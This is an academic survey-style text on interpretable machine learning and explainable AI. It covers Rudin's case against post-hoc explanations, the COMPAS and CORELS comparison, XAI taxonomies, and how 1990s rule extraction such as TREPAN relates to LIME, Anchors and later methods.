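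Lipton saw an advantage in post-hoc methods because they let people interpret an opaque model without giving up its accuracy. He also warned that developers might, deliberately or not, optimise explanations to be convincing rather than true. He compared this to college admissions, where officials may attribute a decision to "leadership" or "originality" when the real cause is racial or gender discrimination.

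### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions such as parole, people should use a readable model instead of explaining a black box. She usually calls a model interpretable if its designer has constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or is consistent with what is known about the subject. BBP's sparse perceptrons are a good example.

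Her argument, published in a journal in 2019, depends mainly on the claim that readable models need not be less accurate. She says this is especially true of structured data with meaningful features, such as a lender's records. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find faults in the data and improve accuracy by much more.

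Her best-known comparison involves COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules that predicts arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

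On data from one Florida county, both had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions.

CORELS works by minimising the share of training cases that the model gets wrong plus a penalty for size:

score = error + λ × size

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. A list with 5 rules and a 12 per cent error scores 0.17, so it beats a list with 12 rules and an 8 per cent error, which scores 0.20. Finding the best list is a hard computing problem in general, but CORELS solved it for the Florida data in under a minute.

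Rudin also suggests why accurate, readable models might often exist. A limited data set is usually not enough to identify one best model. She calls the models with close to the best accuracy the Rashomon set, and argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This is a conjecture about typical data, and she admits that such a model may be hard to find.

Craven and Shavlik's results give Rudin some support. They chose five problems on which networks had beaten C4.5. One was the diagnosis of heart disease, where the network was 84.5 per cent accurate and C4.5's tree 74.6 per cent. TREPAN's tree reached 83.2 per cent, so there was a readable model almost as accurate as the network, which C4.5 had failed to find. But TREPAN used the network to find it. Rudin accepts this use of black boxes, for exploring data rather than making decisions.

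Rudin's claim is harder to establish for photographs, where single pixels mean little. She points to a network by Chen, Li and colleagues that learns typical parts of each class, such as the head of a blue jay, and classifies a new image by adding up its similarities to those parts. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks they built it from. The user sees the parts and the similarity scores that produced the decision, so Rudin says the explanation is not post-hoc. Lipton's explanations by example can look much the same, but they come from a separate search for similar images after the network has classified the photograph. Even in Chen and Li's network, the similarity scores come from earlier layers that the user cannot easily read.

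Rudin next objects that explanations are not faithful to the original model. Her claim that they "must be wrong" is too strong, as the lender's three-feature tree shows. Her better argument is that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs using different features. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data. A surrogate could imitate it fairly well with a rule based on race, and a judge would then think the model used race. Rudin believes the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. She would call such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

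An explanation may also be accurate but leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same. They show which parts of the image the network relied on, but not why those parts are evidence for a dog rather than a flute.

Her two remaining objections concern how people use black boxes. COMPAS scores don't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, without knowing how much it should change the score. Long forms also make typing errors more likely. If each of 130 entries has a 1 per cent chance of an error, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one. When a result looks wrong, staff have to check both the model and its explanation.

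These last objections are weaker against black boxes in general. Rudin herself says that COMPAS is not a machine learning model and would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The harm in this case comes from secrecy and needless inputs, and publishing the formula would remove much of that harm. A hospital that trains its own network on scans has neither problem, but still cannot follow the network's calculations.

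Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally good interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-wrote, describes a stricter rule, under which whoever deploys a black box must prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Such a proof is rarely possible, since failing to find a model does not show that none exists. She and her co-authors accept that the rule would probably keep black boxes out of almost all high-stakes decisions. The reporting requirement seems more practical, and would have made the comparison between COMPAS and three short rules hard to ignore.

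### Replies to the critics

Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations in medicine. They accept that these explanations only approximate how a model works, but deny that this makes them useless. They note that scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false, and that patients rely on doctors whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a diagnosis.

They also cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues (2024), in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw saliency maps. With the maps, the radiologists were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study they cite, by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input.

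The evidence is mixed, as Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge. Some experiments found that explanations made people rely too much on a system or made their decisions worse. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found that some methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. Hatherley and colleagues suggest precautions, such as making clinicians record their own judgement before they see the system's advice.

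Their comparison with human doctors is less convincing. Lipton used the same comparison as a warning, because people also give respectable reasons for bad decisions. Hatherley and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote about a manager who rejects a proposal out of self-interest but blames the budget. Finding more money would not change the manager's mind, so the stated reason is a poor guide to what to do next. Similarly, an applicant who pays off a debt because of an inaccurate explanation could be refused again.

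The radiology experiment also does not test Rudin's main claim. It compared a black box with and without saliency maps, so it supports adding the maps if a hospital has already decided to use the black box. To test whether the hospital should use a black box at all, researchers would have to give some of the radiologists a readable model of similar accuracy.

The dispute continues. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) cites work by Bordt and colleagues, who found that post-hoc explanations fail to serve their purpose in many legal contexts. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* recommends glassbox models for high-stakes uses because they provide "lossless explanations", but a lossless explanation can still be hard to read, as with a deep decision tree.

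*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* claims that the separate mechanism has "no formal connection to the original model". That description fits REX's reconstructed arguments better than it fits saliency maps or Thrun's validity interval analysis, both of which use the network's own weights.

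## How the terms became a standard taxonomy

In 2016 the modern terms appeared in separate papers. Ribeiro and colleagues argued for "model-agnostic" methods and "local" explanations, and Lipton divided transparent models from post-hoc explanations. Over the next four years, survey writers combined these distinctions into one scheme. Meanwhile, a US defence programme helped make "explainable AI" the usual name for the field.

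### The DARPA programme

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme called Explainable AI with two goals. The first was to develop machine learning methods whose models are easier to explain but still perform well. The second was to enable people to understand, manage and "appropriately" trust these systems. Appropriate trust can mean less trust. For example, the students stopped trusting the husky classifier once they saw that it relied on snow.

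Schwalbe and Finzel describe three strategies that DARPA proposed for the first goal. "Deep explanation" combines deep learning with other methods so that people can extract meaningful concepts from what a network has learned. "Interpretable models" are more structured or let people trace causal relationships. "Model induction" uses a model's observed inputs and outputs to infer an approximate model that people can understand.

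TREPAN had already performed model induction in 1996, and this approach is now described as post-hoc, model-agnostic and surrogate explanation. Interpretable models are roughly what researchers now call transparent models. Deep explanation has no single modern equivalent because it could mean either redesigning a network before training or analysing it afterwards.

In an often-cited 2018 survey, Adadi and Berrada credited DARPA with popularizing the name XAI among researchers. Schwalbe and Finzel repeat the claim but link it to a 2019 DARPA paper, so Adadi and Berrada must have had an earlier document in mind.

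In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges toward Responsible AI*, Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2020) counted publications in a large academic database and found that interest in techniques for explaining models did not spread widely until 2017. LIME had appeared the year before, and researchers were also preparing for the European Union's 2018 data protection law, which many expected to give people a right to an explanation. Both may have contributed to the growing interest, but the publication count cannot separate their effects.

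The subject was already large, under the name "interpretability", when DARPA took it up. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, from early 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim found more than 20,000 publications related to interpretability in machine learning from the previous five years.

### What each survey sorted

Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers judged interpretability on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". Their taxonomy therefore sorts ways of testing explanations instead of methods for producing them:

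- In an application-grounded test, people do a real task with the help of the explanation, such as doctors making a diagnosis.
- In a human-grounded test, people do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation.
- A functionally grounded test involves no people and measures a substitute for interpretability, such as the size of a model.

Researchers who counted the conditions in extracted rules were using functionally grounded tests, which substitute a measurable property of the explanation for experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider these tests most suitable when such experiments have already shown that the property is a good substitute.

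They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a person, and say that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". They treat "local" and "global" as features of the user's task, along with the time available and the user's expertise. A scientist who wants to know what governs galaxy formation needs global understanding, while someone asking why a loan application failed needs a local explanation.

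Doshi-Velez and Kim present these features as hypotheses. To test them, they propose a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and performance on the task in each cell. Statistical analysis could then show which tasks have similar needs. Axes found this way would reflect how useful explanations are to people, but every cell requires an experiment in a real application, which they admit would be expensive.

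In 2018 Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues published *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, which sorts methods by the problem they solve. It defines four problems, where b is the black box, D a data set and x a single case:

- **Model explanation:** find a readable model that imitates the whole black box, f(b, D) = c_global.
- **Outcome explanation:** find a readable model that is good enough to explain one prediction, f(b, D) = c_local, and derive the explanation from b, c_local and x.
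- **Inspection:** produce a picture or other representation of how the black box behaves, f(b, D) = v.
- **Transparent box design:** train a readable model directly on the data, L(D) = c.

The first two problems require a surrogate, but inspection does not. The definitions therefore include the distinction between the surrogate and the original model, which few surveys use to classify methods.

Guidotti and colleagues also record the form of the explanation, the type of black box and the type of data. Their "General" column shows whether a method would work on any black box, even if its inventors presented it for only one kind. Their main table lists 22 methods for model explanation and only seven for outcome explanation, though they note that outcome explanation was becoming the most studied. They describe an explanation as an "interface" that must be an accurate stand-in for the decision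 maker and comprehensible to people, but in their conclusion they say researchers still do not agree on what an explanation is.

Arrieta and colleagues arranged about 400 publications in a branching scheme that first separates transparent models from post-hoc explainability. They then divided post-hoc techniques into model-agnostic and model-specific ones, and sorted these by the kind of explanation: text, visualisation, local explanation, example, feature relevance, or "simplification", their term for building a surrogate.

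They adopt Lipton's three levels for transparent models but nest them, so every simulatable model must also be decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton had treated these as separate properties. By his definitions, a short formula with obscure inputs is simulatable but not decomposable, which the nested version does not allow.

Arrieta and colleagues define explainability relative to an audience, as the details and reasons a model gives to help that audience understand how it works. Taken literally, this fits MYCIN better than LIME, because LIME is a separate procedure that supplies reasons for a model. The reference to an audience is the more useful part of the definition. They cite a study in which people correctly estimated outcomes in 10 per cent of cases when researchers reported a regression model's results as probabilities, and in 46 per cent when researchers used natural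 frequencies, such as "3 in 100 people". In their summary table, they list regression models as needing no post-hoc analysis, but they write in the text that non-experts may need it, mainly as visualisations.

Researchers were soon publishing taxonomies in quick succession. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, examined eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found three distinctions in most of them. He calls these stage (ante-hoc or post-hoc), applicability (model-agnostic or model-specific) and scope (local or global).

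### Placing TREPAN, LIME and a saliency map

The table shows how each scheme classifies three methods that work quite differently. The TREPAN entries in the last two rows follow from the definitions.

| Scheme | TREPAN | LIME | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Not placed | Cited only as an example of evaluation in an application | Not placed |
| Guidotti and colleagues | Model explanation, general | Outcome explanation, general | Outcome explanation, not general |
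| Arrieta and colleagues | Post-hoc, by simplification | Post-hoc, model-agnostic, both by simplification and local | Post-hoc, usually model-specific |
| Speith's three core axes | Post-hoc, model-agnostic, global | Post-hoc, model-agnostic, local | Post-hoc, model-specific, local |

TREPAN is fairly easy to classify. Guidotti and colleagues list it as a method for neural networks but mark it as general, which reflects both its original purpose and its wider use.

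LIME is harder to place in a scheme with a single list of explanation types, because it builds a surrogate model, explains a single prediction, reports feature importance and often displays the result as a chart. Arrieta and colleagues put it under both simplification and local explanation. They also discuss it among rule-extraction techniques, although its usual output is a weighted sum.

Saliency maps fit the taxonomy worst. Outcome explanation, by definition, requires a readable model that imitates the black box, but a saliency map is an image and cannot classify anything. Guidotti and colleagues still put "saliency masks", which highlight the decisive parts of an image or text, under outcome explanation. They put the gradient method of Baehrens and colleagues under inspection, along with Integrated Gradients, which attributes a network's prediction to its input features. A gradient-based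 saliency map could reasonably go in either class.

Two other entries conflict with the surveys' own definitions. Guidotti and colleagues list a game-theoretic method by Kononenko and colleagues under transparent box design, a category for methods that take only data as input, yet they describe it as explaining single predictions of any existing black box. Arrieta and colleagues define model-agnostic techniques as working on any model regardless of its internal processing, but they include an image saliency method that works only on differentiable classifiers, those whose gradients can be calculated. This excludes random forests, for example.

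### Whether the axes are independent

Three independent axes with two values each would give eight combinations. Only six occur if "transparent" means that someone explains a model by reading its own structure:

| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Following one applicant's path through the lender's tree | Reading the whole tree |
| Post-hoc, model-specific | Saliency map | Towell and Shavlik's m-of-n rules |
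| Post-hoc, model-agnostic | LIME | TREPAN |

A transparent explanation in this sense comes from reading the model's structure, which depends on the kind of model, so it cannot be model-agnostic. Speith therefore applies the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific only to post-hoc methods, as do Arrieta and colleagues. Vilone and Longo deal with the overlap more simply in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (2021). They sort methods first by output format and then into model-agnostic, model-specific and self-explainable, the three rows of the table.

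Model-agnostic methods can be used on transparent models. For example, the lender can change one answer on a form and rerun its old tree exactly as it would rerun the network. Some post-hoc methods, such as saliency maps, are model-specific because they need the network's weights.

Speith reports that two of the eleven papers exclude visual and local explanations from model-specific methods. He objects that this has no basis, and a saliency map is a counterexample because it is visual, local and model-specific.

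The line between transparent models and black boxes can also move, because a model's type alone does not determine whether people can understand it. Arrieta and colleagues count nearest-neighbour classifiers as transparent, while Craven and Shavlik had suggested using TREPAN to describe them. Guidotti and colleagues report that Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on nearest-neighbour classifiers, and even on decision trees. A prediction based on three similar applicants is easy to follow, but one based on 300 applicants and a complicated measure of similarity is not.

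### Disagreements between taxonomies

Speith found that surveys often put the same method in different categories. LIME appears as a surrogate model in one, as explanation by simplification in another, and as feature importance in a third. The first two labels mean the same thing, and the third describes what the surrogate reports. A newcomer could easily think that the surveys give conflicting accounts of how LIME works.

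The disagreement over Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, another method for attributing a network's output to its inputs, is more serious. One survey classifies DeepLIFT as based on perturbation, meaning changes to the input, and Integrated Gradients as based on gradients. Another classifies Integrated Gradients as a perturbation method and DeepLIFT as one that exploits the network's structure. Both methods compare the input being explained with a reference input and use the network's internal calculations, so each survey picks out a real feature of each method but wrongly treats the two features as alternatives.

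Speith traces many of the conflicts to differences in how the surveys group methods. Some group them by how they work, such as whether they alter inputs, and others by what they produce, such as a surrogate or a list of important features. A method that alters inputs can produce either one, so its place in one classification doesn't determine its place in the other. A developer inventing a method probably needs the first kind of survey, and someone choosing a method for a product probably needs the second.

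Schwalbe and Finzel give another likely reason. In a review of more than 50 surveys, submitted in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023, they describe earlier taxonomies as mostly shallow, limited to a subfield, or serving only to organise a survey's chapters. A chapter plan encourages an author to discuss each method in one place, even if it belongs in several.

Schwalbe and Finzel also give "portability" a new meaning. In 1995 it meant how widely a rule-extraction technique applied across networks and training procedures. They use it for whether a method needs access to a model's internals, which is closer to what the 1995 taxonomy called "translucency".

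In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and her co-authors complain more broadly that the new field of XAI wrongly absorbed the older study of interpretable models, and that review papers have "universally failed" to distinguish explaining a black box from designing a readable model. "Universally" is too strong, because Guidotti and colleagues treat transparent box design as a separate problem, and Arrieta and colleagues begin with the same distinction. The complaint about confusing terminology has more support, because Arrieta and colleagues say that interpretability and explainability are notably different but then define interpretability as an ability to explain something, or convey its meaning, in terms people understand.

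### Proposed additions and recent surveys

Speith's main remedy is a taxonomy that keeps the three core axes and adds separate ones for how a method works, what it produces and the format of its output. A method can have several values on one axis, so LIME can count as both a surrogate and a measure of feature importance. He also proposes a searchable database of methods and a decision tree for choosing among them. These would be more useful to a lender than another diagram, if someone kept them up to date.

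Adding axes does not always improve a taxonomy. Sokol and Flach proposed more than 30, and Speith points out that so many are hard to keep track of. He suggests fidelity as a possible addition, but it would work poorly as a fixed label for a method. TREPAN, for instance, matched the network that controlled a lift more closely than the one that predicted exchange rates, so fidelity has to be measured for each explanation and each model.

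Guidotti and colleagues identified two other practical questions but left them out of their scheme because they found too little research on them. One is whether the user can query the black box at will or only study a fixed set of past decisions. The other is whether the user knows all the features the black box relies on. If a vendor gives the lender only a file of 5,000 past decisions, the lender cannot run TREPAN in its usual form, even though the method is model-agnostic. If the vendor's model also uses data from another source, an explanation based only on the application form may give the wrong reason for a refusal.

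The 2026 surveys of tissue analysis and of the fairness of explanations still use the three core axes. The tissue analysis survey adds a regional level, which resembles the "cohort" level that Sokol and Flach had proposed earlier for groups of cases. The fairness survey also sorts explanations by their form, as Vilone and Longo had done.

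## How 1990s rule extraction relates to later explainable AI

Current taxonomies put TREPAN and LIME in the same scheme, but this does not show that LIME grew out of TREPAN. Later explanation methods may descend from rule extraction, or researchers may have reinvented the older methods without knowing them. The later methods may also address a different problem, in which case the resemblance means little.

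### Evidence for each account

The best evidence that a later method came from an earlier one would be a paper that takes a specific technique from the earlier work and credits it, or researchers continuing their own work. A citation alone is weaker evidence, because researchers may come across an earlier paper after designing their own method.

A technique is reinvented only if its later authors arrived at it without knowing it already existed. A missing citation is consistent with reinvention but doesn't prove it, because authors often leave out work they know. To test whether the later work addresses a different problem, we can suppose that the older method works perfectly and ask whether it would answer the later question.

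Similarity alone cannot show whether a later method was derived from an earlier one or invented independently. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) describes a "causal index" that Baba, Enbutu and Yoda published in 1990. It multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output and adds up the products. Suppose income feeds two hidden units with weights of 2 and −1, and those units feed the output with weights of 3 and 4. The index is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 4 = 2, so a higher income tends to raise the output.

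The gradients in a saliency map come from the same sum as the causal index, except that each product is also multiplied by the slope of every unit's activation curve along the path. Those slopes depend on the input, so the gradient varies from one applicant to the next, while the causal index is the same for everyone. Applying the chain rule to a network gives this sum, so saliency maps could easily have appeared without the causal index.

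SHAP's central formula comes from game theory, and it shares with rule extraction only the practice of running a model on altered inputs. No single account of how rule extraction relates to later methods is therefore likely to fit them all. TREPAN and LIME are a better test of the relationship because they work in such similar ways.

### TREPAN and LIME side by side

The table compares the two methods as their creators first published them.

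| | TREPAN | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| What it asks the model | The class of a complete list of feature values | The probability of a class, or a yes-or-no answer, for an altered input |
| How it makes new inputs | Draws feature values according to their frequencies in the training data, within the limits set by earlier tests | Removes random parts of one input |
| Region covered | All inputs | The surroundings of one input |
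| Form of the surrogate | A decision tree with m-of-n tests | Usually a short weighted sum |
| Limit on size | 15 tests in the 1996 experiments | A fixed number of parts, such as 10 patches of a photograph |
| Measure of agreement | Share of test cases that get the same class | Squared difference between outputs, weighted by proximity |
| Intended reader | Designers and end-users | Machine learning practitioners and lay people |

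Both methods generate inputs, run the black-box model on them and fit a small, readable model to its outputs. Both also evaluate the readable model by how closely it matches the black box, rather than by how often it gives the correct answer.

The main difference is the region covered, and the five-input unit shows its effect. A TREPAN-style tree needs only two tests to match the unit on all 32 inputs. It first tests whether x1 is yes, then whether at least two of "x2 is yes", "x3 is yes" and "x5 is no" hold.

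For the case (1,1,1,0,0), LIME with a medium width gave x1 a weight of 0.97 and x2, x3 and x5 about 0.16 each. If we count any result above 0.5 as "true", this weighted sum gives "true" whenever x1 is yes. It agrees with the unit on 24 of the 32 inputs, a fidelity of 75 per cent by TREPAN's measure, so it describes the whole unit poorly. It describes the unit's behaviour near this case well, since agreement rises to about 97.5 per cent when we weight the inputs by their proximity to the case.

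Craven had suggested holding some features constant so that TREPAN would describe only part of the input space. LIME's proximity weights have a similar but more gradual effect, because they give distant inputs less weight without excluding them. The idea of describing part of a model therefore predates LIME's publication in 2016, but building the whole method around one prediction was a real change.

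LIME can also explain a model in terms of words or image patches that the model does not use, whereas TREPAN's tests always refer to the model's own features.

Rule extraction in the 1990s and later explainable AI had fairly similar intended readers. Craven and Shavlik wrote that designers and end-users must understand how a system reaches its decisions to have confidence in it. They measured comprehensibility by counting the tests and feature mentions in a decision tree. On a problem about protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 tests and 36 feature mentions, while C4.5's averaged 155 of each. Ribeiro and colleagues instead showed their explanations to people and recorded what those people decided.

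Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin also distinguished trusting a model from trusting a single prediction enough to act on it. In their example, a model diagnoses flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor could also follow this patient's path through a TREPAN tree, as long as the tree agrees with the network it approximates about that patient. On Craven and Shavlik's promoter data, the tree and the network disagreed in about one case in seven. A perfectly faithful tree would remove that problem, but it might be far too large to read.

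The comparison therefore supports part of the "different problem" account. TREPAN and LIME share a technique, but a doctor deciding about one patient, unlike an auditor checking the whole model, can accept an explanation that is wrong about other patients.

### What later authors knew

LIME's creators cited Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN paper in their 2016 defence of model-agnostic methods. The citation makes it unlikely that they developed LIME entirely independently of the earlier work, but it doesn't show that LIME began as a modified TREPAN. LIME's proximity weights have no counterpart in TREPAN.

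Guidotti and colleagues included TREPAN in their 2018 survey but suggested that a much later method was the first model-agnostic one. They seem to have overlooked one of the TREPAN paper's main claims, that its method was not limited to neural networks.

Later histories differ on how much attention the 1990s deserve. In *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021) present the work of the 1990s and later explainable AI as fairly continuous. They write that explanations of black boxes are often readable models that imitate them, and cite both the 1995 survey of rule extraction and the 2018 survey by Guidotti and colleagues. They also group TREPAN with the decision trees that Frosst and Hinton extracted from networks in 2017. They treat Towell and Shavlik's work separately because its readable model refines rules that people had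 used to build the network.

The short history in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) goes straight from MYCIN and REX to surrogates for machine learning models. This gap could lead a newcomer to think that surrogates were a recent idea, but it is weak evidence about what the designers of later methods had read.

Some researchers use both vocabularies. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* has four current terms in its title and also lists "rule extraction" among its keywords, so in this paper at least, the newer terms describe the old activity.

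### Why rule extraction had less impact than its creators hoped

Well before LIME, Craven and Shavlik (1999) wrote in *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?* that rule extraction had not had as much impact as it should have after nearly a decade of active research. They thought the need for it was greater than ever, and that it could still succeed if researchers attended to several neglected issues.

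*The Truth is in There: Rule Extraction from Opaque Models Using Genetic Programming* (Johansson, König and Niklasson, 2004) summarises Craven and Shavlik's five criteria for rule extraction: comprehensibility, fidelity, accuracy, scalability and generality. Craven and Shavlik complained that most researchers tested only the first three. A scalable method has to keep its running time manageable and its rules readable as networks and data sets grow.

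They called for methods that let users give up some fidelity for a shorter description, and for "anytime" methods, which a user can interrupt to get the best result so far. They also argued that to become widely accepted, a method must not depend on special training or a narrow class of networks.

Johansson and colleagues took up this programme with G-REX, which searches for rules using a kind of genetic algorithm and needs only the black box's predictions. Each candidate's score rewards agreement with the black box and penalises length, and the user can change the balance between the two.

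Johansson and colleagues tested it on car advertising. Each week, interviewers asked people which car adverts they remembered. The task was to predict, four weeks ahead, whether a make would have a "good week", roughly a week in the top third. The inputs were spending on four groups of media and earlier interview results. They trained the models on 100 weeks and tested them on another 50. The figures are average accuracy across four makes, in per cent.

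| Model | Make mentioned first | Make mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 82 | 84 |
| Single tree (C5.0, a successor to C4.5) | 62 | 70 |
| Boosted trees | 67 | 77 |
| G-REX rules from the networks | 85 | 84 |
| G-REX rules from the boosted trees | 68 | 73 |

G-REX worked on two quite different kinds of model, and the rules it extracted from the networks were as accurate as the networks or slightly more accurate. This result supports Craven and Shavlik's demand for generality, although the test was small and covered only four makes of car.

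Johansson and colleagues were less careful about fidelity. They inferred it mainly from the similar accuracy of the rules and the networks. But for Hyundai, the networks were right in about 74 per cent of the weeks in which people mentioned the make first, and the rules in about 94 per cent. The two must therefore have disagreed in at least 20 per cent of those weeks, which puts fidelity at 80 per cent at most. In Zhou's terms, the study extracted good rules using networks, but the rules are a doubtful description of those networks.

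A thesis on the method, *Rule extraction - the key to accurate and comprehensible data mining models*, concludes that no earlier algorithm had met all five criteria. Little had changed by 2010, when Diederich, Tickle and Geva, two of whom had helped create the 1995 taxonomy, reviewed the field in *Quo Vadis?*. They noted some significant applications but found that data mining tools generally did not include rule extraction from networks. They blamed poor evaluation techniques and a shortage of large benchmark data sets.

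Low demand probably mattered too. In 1997 Craven and Shavlik wrote that people seldom used neural networks for data mining because the models were incomprehensible and slow to train. Rule extraction addressed only the first problem. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found many rule-extraction papers from the 1990s and fewer afterward, a decline they tentatively attribute to waning interest in neural networks.

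The popularity of other classifiers explains only part of this decline. A method that reads a network's weights can't be applied to boosted trees, but TREPAN and G-REX don't need the weights, so they can be used with other classifiers. Some researchers did extend rule extraction to the newly popular classifiers, and *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles* also covers boosted trees and support vector machines. It reports Alex Freitas's point that a smaller set of rules is not necessarily easier to understand. Freitas proposed measuring the size of the explanation for each prediction, which suits an applicant who reads only the rule that decided their case.

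The decline began around 2000 and deep networks only became widespread in the following decade, so large networks and image inputs cannot have caused it, though they may explain why the older methods did not return to the centre of the field when neural networks did. A test in a global tree should mean the same thing for every input. In a photograph, a pixel that shows a dog's ear will show grass if the dog moves slightly, so a rule about that pixel is almost useless to a reader. LIME avoids this problem by dividing each photograph into its own patches, which need not match those in any other photograph. For images, this is a strong practical reason to explain one prediction at a time.

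### Automata from recurrent networks

Rule extraction continued under its own name for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward in their hidden units. If-then rules about fixed inputs describe such networks badly, so researchers often extract a finite automaton instead, a set of states with instructions for moving between them.

Suppose a network has learned to accept strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s. The matching automaton has two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", changes state at every 1, keeps its state at every 0, and accepts the string if it finishes in "even". This description covers strings of any length, unlike a list of example strings.

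In 1996, Omlin and Giles published a method for finding such states inside the network. It divides each hidden unit's range of activation into intervals and treats each combination of intervals as a possible state. With eight units and five intervals each, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, but the program only has to follow those the network reaches. It then merges states that behave identically. By 2005, the field was large enough for Jacobsson to give it its own taxonomy in *Rule extraction from recurrent neural networks*.

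In 2018, Weiss and colleagues instead used an established algorithm that learns automata through queries. It first queries the network for its classifications of chosen strings, as TREPAN does for chosen applicants. Once it has a candidate automaton, it searches for a string that the automaton and the network classify differently, and uses that string to correct the automaton. This search uses the network's internal states, so the method is not entirely black-box.

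Continuity is easy to see in the task, which had barely changed since 1996. The use of queries has a broader origin, because both Craven and Weiss drew on the theory of learning by asking questions. Two methods can therefore resemble each other because they share a source outside rule extraction.

### Rules and trees from deep networks

El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on rule extraction from feedforward networks and counted 81 distinct methods. Of these, 78 describe the whole network and three explain single decisions. Most were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers.

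DeepRED, from 2016, extends an earlier decompositional method called CRED to networks with several hidden layers. Combining the rules from successive layers can produce an enormous number of rules. If each unit in a network with two hidden layers has four rules, and each rule has three conditions on the layer below, the combined rules for a single output unit can number about 67 million before simplification.

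1. One rule for the output has three conditions on the second hidden layer.
2. Each of those conditions can hold in four ways, so replacing them gives 4³ = 64 rules, each with nine conditions on the first hidden layer.
3. Replacing those nine conditions turns each of the 64 rules into 4⁹ = 262,144 rules about the inputs, or nearly 17 million in all.

Many of these rules will be redundant or contradictory, and the program has to handle them. DeepRED prunes unimportant inputs to reduce the work. REM-D, a later version, merges rules as soon as it generates them, and another method, ECLAIRE, tries to avoid running times that grow exponentially with the depth of the network. These methods continue the decompositional research of the 1990s and face the same main difficulty.

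Other researchers continued TREPAN's approach. In 2017 Bastani and colleagues extracted decision trees from black boxes by sampling new inputs from a distribution fitted to the training data. Frosst and Hinton trained trees on a network's probabilities instead of its final classes. If the lender's network gives two applicants probabilities of approval of 0.51 and 0.99, TREPAN records "approve" for both, while Frosst and Hinton's tree can also learn from the probabilities that the first applicant is a borderline case. However, each test in their trees combines all the inputs in a weighted sum, which is harder to read than a question about income.

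El Mekkaoui and colleagues conclude that model-agnostic surrogates are the most appropriate kind of rule extraction for deep networks. They start from properties that Thrun wanted in 1995: a method should work on any network, however it was trained, and produce correct, compact rules. Surrogates meet the first requirement, but El Mekkaoui and colleagues concede that they are only approximations and may be inaccurate. A hospital that needs proof that its network never makes a particular mistake still needs something closer to Thrun's validity interval analysis. El Mekkaoui and colleagues also base their recommendation on the methods' designs, without comparing them experimentally on deep networks.

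### Rules for single predictions

Some later methods combine LIME's focus on one case with the kind of rules extracted in the 1990s. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who created LIME, introduced one such method, Anchors, in 2018. It explains a prediction with a rule that lists some features of the case. The prediction should stay the same in nearly all altered versions of the case that keep those features.

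An anchor is close to a valid rule in Craven's sense, as the five-input unit shows. For the input (1,1,1,0,0), if we keep x1 and x2 fixed and let the other inputs vary, with yes and no equally likely, the output stays true in 75 per cent of cases. If we also keep x3 fixed, the output stays true in every case. "x1, x2 and x3 are yes" is therefore a perfect anchor and also one of the unit's three maximally general rules.

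Thrun's program had also built rules outward from single training cases, but it needed the network's weights, and Thrun wanted a set of rules for the whole network. Anchors estimates from samples how often its rule holds, so it works on any model but cannot prove the rule. El Mekkaoui and colleagues group Anchors with the early searches for rules and write that all methods in the group give global explanations, which is wrong for Anchors.

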